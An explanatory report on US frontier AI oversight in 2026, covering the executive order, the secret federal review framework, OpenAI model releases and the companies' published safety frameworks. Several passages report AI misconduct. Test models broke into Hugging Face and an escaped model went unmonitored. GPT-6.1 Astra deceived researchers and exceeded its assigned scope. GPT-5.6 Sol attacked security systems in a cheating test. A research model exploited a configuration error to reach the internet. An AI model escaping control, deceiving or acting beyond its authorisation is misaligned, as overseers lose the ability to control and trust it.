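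Federal testing survived the repeal because it was based on agreements with companies. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let government testers use their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the testing body and renamed it CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and said it had renegotiated the two from 2024.

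The five companies now knew who would test their models, but outsiders learned little about the tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about them. CAISI was also short of money and stable leadership. Its previous director had reportedly lost the job after four days. Its budget is $15 million, while Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under Trump's AI plan.

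### What the executive order sets up

The official text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
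3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent help with a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme.

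The 30-day limit was a political compromise. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump rejected a draft with a 90-day review, fearing it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, who had reportedly persuaded Trump to hold off, dropped his opposition once the review period was shortened.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day limit runs until trusted partners get the model, not until public release, as press reports often say. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. A developer planning to launch publicly on October 1 therefore can't tell from the order when to give the government the model. To allow for a full review, it must do so by August 18 if the partners need two weeks, or by July 3 if they need 60 days.

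The order also does not specify what happens if the agencies have not finished after 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree about how to fix a flaw. The Brennan Center reads it as letting the developer release the model anyway, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation.

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what agencies can create under that section, and another clause preserves their powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore still use export law, and did so ten days later. Developers also cannot use the order to hold officials to the 30 days in court, because it creates no enforceable rights.

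### The GPT-5.6 release

OpenAI went through a version of this process before the agencies had finished designing it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners at first. Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, although an official has described an unsuccessful request that Anthropic pause a release. On June 24 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

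OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26 but began a limited preview that day instead. Altman announced the change as "bad news" in a post that appears in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

Accounts of the government's role in choosing customers differ. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) relays OpenAI's account that it shared names and the government gave feedback. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman was blunter with staff, telling them the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

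OpenAI's own frontier safety framework does not explain the delay, because GPT-5.6 had not reached its "critical" level of hacking ability. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber". Officials may have been following a rough rule, but the decision was still ad hoc, because they had not published the rule and the separate framework that was supposed to contain one was not due until August 1.

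The intervention in OpenAI's release was much milder than the order against Anthropic. Altman told staff to expect a wide release a couple of weeks after the preview, and on July 8, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had already spent 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against its own safeguards, and it planned to use the wait for two more weeks of attacks by human testers.

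The White House denied giving a green light, saying it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials had asked for a limit and then stopped asking for it. That was not legal approval, but OpenAI could treat it as approval when choosing a launch date.

The difference between a signed approval and officials merely dropping their objections would matter more if something went wrong later. A company can ask for the reasons behind a signed approval and hold the agency to it, but without one it has no approval to cite if officials object again. Anthropic had much the same problem with Fable 5 in June.

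### The framework nobody outside may read

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The executive order did not require officials to publish them.

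Outsiders know about the federal review framework mostly from leaks, and the fullest account is *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, and officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible. Several officials will run the review instead of a single agency. They will keep submitted models in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff may be unable to use their model freely while the government tests it.

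One advantage of testing a launch-ready model is that the results apply to the product people will use. But if the testers find a serious flaw at that stage, the developer has less time to fix it and more reason to dispute the finding.

Models with published weights appear to be exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption spares their developers a delay, but according to Nolan, some of them dislike it because customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The exemption is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. However, US officials worry most about open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which a voluntary American scheme was never likely to cover.

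In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text of its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews. In October, Gold described another push by Democrats (2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

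The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government reached an agreement with the group that month but later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

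Its refusal came in a letter of October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and the index that came with it. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and is withholding every page:

| Records | Date | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 pages) | July 31 | The framework itself |
| 1 (7 pages) | May 24 | A draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on legal authority |
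| 28 (46 pages) | June 25 to September 17 | Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model |

In the dispute over GPT-5.6, "approving access customer by customer" seems a better description than "feedback", because the earliest of the 28 messages dates from the day before the preview and the index describes the partners as cleared. The messages also continue for weeks after officials had finished the framework, so choosing customers this way was evidently more than a stopgap.

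According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is believable for the hacking benchmark, because a hostile government could learn from it which abilities American officials fear most and which they have overlooked, and a developer could train a model to score low on the known tasks. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, which offices take part or what follows a bad result. A seven-page framework probably contains a good deal of this information. The government says it cannot separate out any part that is safe to release, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether that is right.

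### Astra

At the start of September, OpenAI went through the voluntary review again with a more dangerous model, GPT-6 Astra, the first that the company placed at its own "critical" level for hacking. Altman told Axios that the administration had reviewed the model and that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

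Its successor had a simpler launch. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the new models to paying ChatGPT users, coders and outside developers all on November 17.

These launches fit the idea that OpenAI has learned what to expect. In June it had to change its plans late, but by September the government had finished its review before the rollout began. Outsiders can't check this idea very far, because neither OpenAI nor the government has said how long the Astra review took or what the testers found. If the government also reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, a competitor could not tell from the launch how long that review took.

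Altman called the process "productive" in September and "very productive" in July. OpenAI has more models to release, which gives him a reason to be polite about the people reviewing them. But he had complained publicly when the government limited GPT-5.6, and had told staff that the arrangement was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model", so his later praise is some evidence that the review has become tolerable for OpenAI. It is only weak evidence that a company on bad terms with the administration would find the review tolerable.

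### Is it licensing by another name?

The Center for American Progress makes the charge of de facto licensing most fully. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to one because the administration now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. In its view, the export order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. It also imagines officials using secret discretion to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, without anyone finding out.

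Critics on the right reached a similar view earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the executive order had created an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". But Thierer wants the government to control releases less, while the Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily that courts could review. The Center also says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

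A voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice even if no official threatens anyone. Suppose taking part delays a launch and costs a developer $30 million, while an export order like the one in June would cost it $500 million. If taking part removes the risk of such an order, the developer will take part whenever it thinks staying out carries more than a 6% chance of one. After June 12, many executives would have put the chance higher than that. The government could make the scheme voluntary in substance by promising that declining a review will not itself lead to sanctions, but Kessler's remark about the "tools" at his bureau's disposal suggested that declining might.

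Courts offer limited protection to a company that wants to refuse review. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge called the government's earlier actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless". But the ruling came six months after the actions began, and a frontier model may lose its lead over competitors in less time. Another court later upheld one of the actions.

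Defenders of the scheme can reply that OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. A source told Axios that the company was working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the order against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation. Just Security suggests that large companies may like a system built on official discretion because they expect to influence the officials and because it helps keep out smaller rivals. If so, companies volunteer because they benefit, and the public has as much reason to worry as if the government had forced them.

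Fear and self-interest would both lead a company to submit its model, so OpenAI's submission doesn't show which mattered more. A refusal would be better evidence, because the charge of de facto licensing would look much weaker if a developer declined the review, released a Mythos-class model and faced no penalty. The closest case so far is Fable 5, which stayed online for several hours after officials reportedly demanded its withdrawal. Commerce then imposed the export controls.

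"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the most capable closed models were treated in June and July, and probably since. It does not fit open models, which the framework leaves out, or ordinary models that officials have shown no interest in reviewing. Even where the term fits, developers have to comply much as licence applicants would, but without most of the usual protections. Applicants for a normal licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision and appeal against it. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

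### Who can plan better now?

| Group | What it can foresee | What it still can't |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers of closed models | The steps, the 30-day limit and whom to call | How officials will interpret the undefined terms, and what follows a bad result |
| Smaller developers of closed models | That a review exists | Whether their models count, and what a review would involve |
| Developers of open models | That officials will probably not ask to test their models first | Whether customers will insist on a reviewed model |
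| Businesses that use the models | That some launches will come in stages | How to become a trusted partner, or how long they will wait if they are not one |
| Government testers | That major models will usually reach them before release | Whether they will have the staff to test them in 30 days |

Large developers gained the most predictability, but the evidence for even that comes mainly from one company and a few launches. None of those launches was refused, and a company most needs to know the procedure when its release is refused. The framework is also a seven-page unpublished document that officials could rewrite quickly, and companies outside the scheme might learn of a change only when a competitor's launch was delayed.

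The order in principle lets a small developer ask the government whether its model is covered, but the developer would have to ask without knowing what it was agreeing to. If it instead guesses that its model is below the threshold and releases it, it takes a risk that a larger company could remove with a phone call. The two supporting declarations from business people in the Protect Democracy lawsuit are relevant here. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) is by the founder of Legion LegalTech, the company that sued when it lost access to Fable 5, and *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026) is by a partner in a firm that builds and funds start-ups.

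The choice of trusted partners creates a similar divide among customers, because a bank or hospital that gets a model early has a head start on attackers. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Just Security notes that within a day, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the agencies "proactively" and position themselves for selection. The advice is sensible, and unpublished rules encourage this kind of lobbying. Foreign governments face similar uncertainty. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with them.

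The government is clearly better placed in one respect, because officials could test Astra before its release, whereas in June Lutnick had to decide about a model that was already public. But officials may struggle to use the extra time well. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helped design the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Authority is also split among agencies. The NSA decides which models count, several offices run the review, and Commerce has only a consulting role under the order, yet Commerce took Anthropic's models offline. A developer could therefore satisfy the offices running the review and still face action from Commerce.

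The administration has been more open about a separate, nonbinding accord with the leading developers. On December 3, it and the developers agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

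## Do developers' published frameworks let outsiders predict what they will do?

GPT-6 Astra went through a federal review before its release in September 2026, and OpenAI also had to assess it under its own published frontier safety framework. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers publish frameworks too. If companies follow them, outsiders should be able to predict, at least roughly, when a company will release a model, restrict it or hold it back.

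### How a framework turns a danger into a decision

Companies use different terms, but most frameworks take a model through similar steps. OpenAI took Astra through them in about four weeks.

1. The company names a danger to track. One of OpenAI's is hacking.
2. It sets a capability threshold. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.
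3. It tests the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known vulnerabilities. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Outside that test, experts watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer.
4. It adds safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and added monitors that can stop unauthorised actions.
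5. Someone decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.
6. The company publishes its results, usually in a "system card" at launch.

An outsider could easily follow how OpenAI applied the threshold, because it kept almost exactly to the published wording. The decision to release was much harder to foresee. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for a Critical model it must also do this during development. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every jailbreak had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight would get past the refusals about half the time, though other safeguards might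 still stop them. A reader who had all these figures on August 31 could not have told from the framework whether OpenAI would consider them good enough.

In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later judges each risk against them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the practices emerging at frontier developers often depart from established frameworks. OpenAI specifies in advance which abilities are dangerous, but largely leaves it to decision-makers to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

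Even a firm instruction can be read in more than one way. The framework's 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might be at that level, it paused only the work that did not meet its new security controls. A strict reader would have expected all development of Astra to stop, but OpenAI could answer that the new controls were the safeguards the rule required.

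### From White House promises to company rules

Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, consider it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies would test for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and models copying themselves. They also promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" within the commitments' scope, but they did not promise any particular response if a test went badly.

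Frameworks were meant to fill that gap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had proposed that developers tie their safeguards to what their models could do. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. They agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that point. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) was its progress report for Paris.

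The Seoul commitments made frameworks normal, but the frameworks differ because each company chose its own thresholds. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since required many developers to publish some form of framework.

### What the three companies promise

The table compares Anthropic's February 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework (which OpenAI is now rewriting), and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

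| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Main promise | Publish regular reports on the risks of its models | Sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before deploying it | Review the safety case for a model that reaches a threshold before full release |
| Only intended | Goals in a published safety roadmap | Specific safeguards, which it gives as illustrations | Levels of security, which it recommends to the whole industry |
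| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Top management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company, with board oversight | The company |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of the company's directors, is the closest thing in the table to an outside check. Otherwise, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are employees or directors of the company that wants to sell it.

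The people applying a framework can also change while its text stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can easily compare two versions of a framework, but they have no similarly easy way to check who applies it or how much authority those people have.

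### Revisions, and rivals who do not comply

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version allows it to deploy a model rated "high" if the safeguards are sufficient. The new rule may be only slightly looser in practice, since good safeguards could also bring a dangerous model down to "medium" under the old one. OpenAI more clearly narrowed the framework by removing persuasion from the risks it tracks, saying it would address that risk in other ways.

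The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

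These clauses have a reasonable basis. If anyone can download a model that helps people attack power stations, a second company's safeguards against the same attacks protect the public less. But the clauses make each company harder to predict, because an outsider must also predict what its rivals will do.

Suppose three companies each have a 90% chance of keeping their safeguards if neither of the others drops theirs. Without clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor does, an outsider can be 90% confident that any one of them will keep its safeguards. If the companies first decide independently, and all relax as soon as one does, that confidence falls to 0.9³, or about 73%. The real clauses only permit a company to relax, so the effect should be smaller.

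In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. The change might have been sensible, since few companies can stop a skilled employee who already has access, but someone who relied on the April text would have been wrong about the security required for Claude Opus 4.

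Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rolled back its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Later in 2026 it delayed its next model by at least six weeks anyway, so dropping the promise did not mean it would never pause.

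OpenAI has come to a similar view, arguing that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. In December it proposed that developers agree on shared limits and prove their safeguards adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal left undecided what the first limit would be and how developers would pass it.

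Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, judges these changes more harshly. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Haykel and Kimball write that within two years all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their safety promises, with no outside standard to prevent it. They do not list the cases. Anthropic's deleted pause is the best example of walking back, and Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report is a fair candidate for working around.

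The charge applies better to OpenAI's 2025 revision than to its conduct since summer 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI left the escaped model unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do.

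OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, holding back its largest planned run for longer, and starting to monitor its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run them. OpenAI also said its approach had to go beyond the current Preparedness Framework.

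ARI is right that nothing outside the companies stopped them from weakening their promises. But a company that tightens its rules without notice is also hard to predict. In August, a customer waiting for Astra could not have learned about the new monitoring from the framework, because OpenAI had only just invented it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Almost any decision looks foreseeable afterwards. A fairer test is whether a careful reader of the framework would have expected it a week beforehand.

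Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available. It published a short card in mid-April and gave more detail later.

A reader would probably have expected the card at launch, because Google had signed the 2023 commitments, which called for reports on significant public releases, and within days anyone with a Google account could use the model. But the commitments set no deadline for a report. Google DeepMind's framework also tied its final review to "general availability", so a very attentive reader might have noticed that an experimental release could come before that review. Even that reader could not have known that Google would treat its best model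 as an experimental release.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which also call for transparency about safety measures. Google said it was honouring them. The dispute was possible because neither the commitments nor the framework defined when a model counts as released.

In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, but it did reach an early warning level for hacking. The delay mattered because outsiders used the model for the first weeks with no report from which to learn this.

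### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of the model's hacking ability, offering it only to partners in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, and Anthropic said in the model's system card that the decision to restrict the model did not stem from the policy's requirements. Someone who read only the policy would have expected a normal launch with safeguards, and could not have predicted how long the restriction would last. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, two months later.

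Here the company was more careful than its rules required. Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who thinks developers restrict such models because they are "genuinely worried". OpenAI had also limited its GPT-Rosalind model to qualified customers and gave fairly vague reasons.

Outsiders could learn something from these decisions that was not in the frameworks. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, starting with businesses, Ruberry noted the resemblance to Mythos. By then, outsiders could reasonably guess that any model with a large jump in hacking ability would have a restricted first release. But when the policy does not require a restriction, an executive can decline to add it next time, without notice and without breaking a promise.

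### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But during testing it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar 2026).

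Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

Neither problem matches a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, whose levels measure what a model can do, such as hack a bank. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. The framework's general requirement for sufficient safeguards could cover such behaviour, but a reader would not have found a rule that the release of a less honest model must be delayed.

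OpenAI's announcements were a better guide. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had written in *Path to Astra* that models this good at hacking needed "a very high standard for alignment", meaning that they reliably act as intended. It also reported results from a simulated hacking test designed to catch models that cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A reader could infer that OpenAI would be reluctant to release a successor that behaved worse.

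Even then, outsiders could not have forecast the decision, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-6.1 Astra had scored. Companies usually publish test results when they launch a model, so outsiders see the results only once the decision has been made. OpenAI gave earlier notice for GPT-6 Astra, warning in August that the model might be Critical and confirming this two days before release. Such early disclosure may help outsiders more than additional rules would.

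The shelving is decent evidence that OpenAI's safety review can stop a product the company wants to sell, but it doesn't show that the review always works. The day after the announcement, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

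OpenAI described its newer process in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and EconoTimes summarises it in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A model now passes through three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. At the research stage, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet and has teams of its own models try to escape. Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI checks whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors would catch it if it didn't. Outside parties test the most capable models before public release.

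OpenAI says its stronger evidence requirements slow releases, and names GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it has held back. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. An outsider can now predict that OpenAI may hold a model back at either of two reviews, one before employees use it and one before the public does, and that it may do so for bad behaviour as well as dangerous ability. They would still need the pass mark and the scores to predict whether a particular model will pass.

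OpenAI also wants similar reviews before training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration for now and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

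### The same practices, written for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The document restates much of OpenAI's practice as legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) said the same day that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

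The governance framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It defines severe harm partly in numbers, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. For most of these dangers it sets three tiers of ability, and the top tier for hacking closely matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI must add safeguards or not deploy the model.

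One passage did help readers predict what OpenAI would do. OpenAI wrote that it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. In August it treated Astra the same way, announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability and imposing stricter controls before it had finished testing.

Other parts of the document leave a lot open. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Relying on judgment is probably unavoidable, since test scores can mislead, but two honest experts could reach different answers from the same results. The tiers for loss of control, which cover deception and unauthorised action, are mostly "exploratory". GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of this type, so the governance framework would not have made that decision much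 easier to foresee than the older framework did.

OpenAI can also change the document fairly quickly. Its legal staff oversee changes, and two boards see the important ones "for oversight". OpenAI publishes changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule on October 1, release a model under the new rule on October 2, and publish the change and its reasons on October 31. In 2024 Anthropic promised to publish changes to its policy before they took effect, which is much more useful to anyone trying to plan.

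The governance framework has one clear advantage over the Preparedness Framework, because California can penalise a large developer for not following its own published framework. The risk of a penalty also gives OpenAI a reason to write the governance framework cautiously, since a vague promise is harder to break. That risk may also be why OpenAI keeps its more ambitious aims in a separate document.

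The arrangement is coherent in that OpenAI can obey both texts by following the stricter one. Readers have more trouble predicting what OpenAI will do, because the company acknowledges that the two texts may define catastrophic risk differently.

### A pact with no enforcer

On September 29, 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page pact with President Trump. The administration set the pact's first deadlines in December. Basu calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred name for AI.

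The pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Going by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they come to roughly this:

1. Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models.
2. They give the staff responsible for oversight enough power to stop models from hacking or entering systems they should not.
3. Outside evaluators assess the company.
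4. An independent committee at board level reviews reports on how well the controls are working.

The 2023 commitments already included outside testing. The board committee is a more useful addition, because it would give safety staff someone to appeal to above the executives who want to launch. OpenAI already had such a committee, so the biggest change may be at companies without one.

Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but announced no penalties and named no agency to enforce it. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually acts when a company breaks its promises to consumers.

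The lack of a penalty also reduces predictability, because signatories know what they have promised but have little idea what would happen if they broke the promise. A signatory that skips its audit might suffer only bad publicity. But the administration has punished an AI company before without a published rule, and officials could treat a breach as a reason to do it again.

Even the pact's supporters mostly called it a start, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Londono (2026) calls the pact "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered, in a post for the libertarian Cato Institute titled *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

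Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was much less impressed. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks, because the American public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

Supporters fairly point out that six competitors agreed in one day to something Congress had failed to pass, but a one-page pact with no thresholds or penalties is easier to agree on. The pact also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so a signatory cannot tell how long the pact's commitments will be its only federal obligations. The December deadlines at least give outsiders something definite to check.

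## Do the frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU form one stable set of rules?

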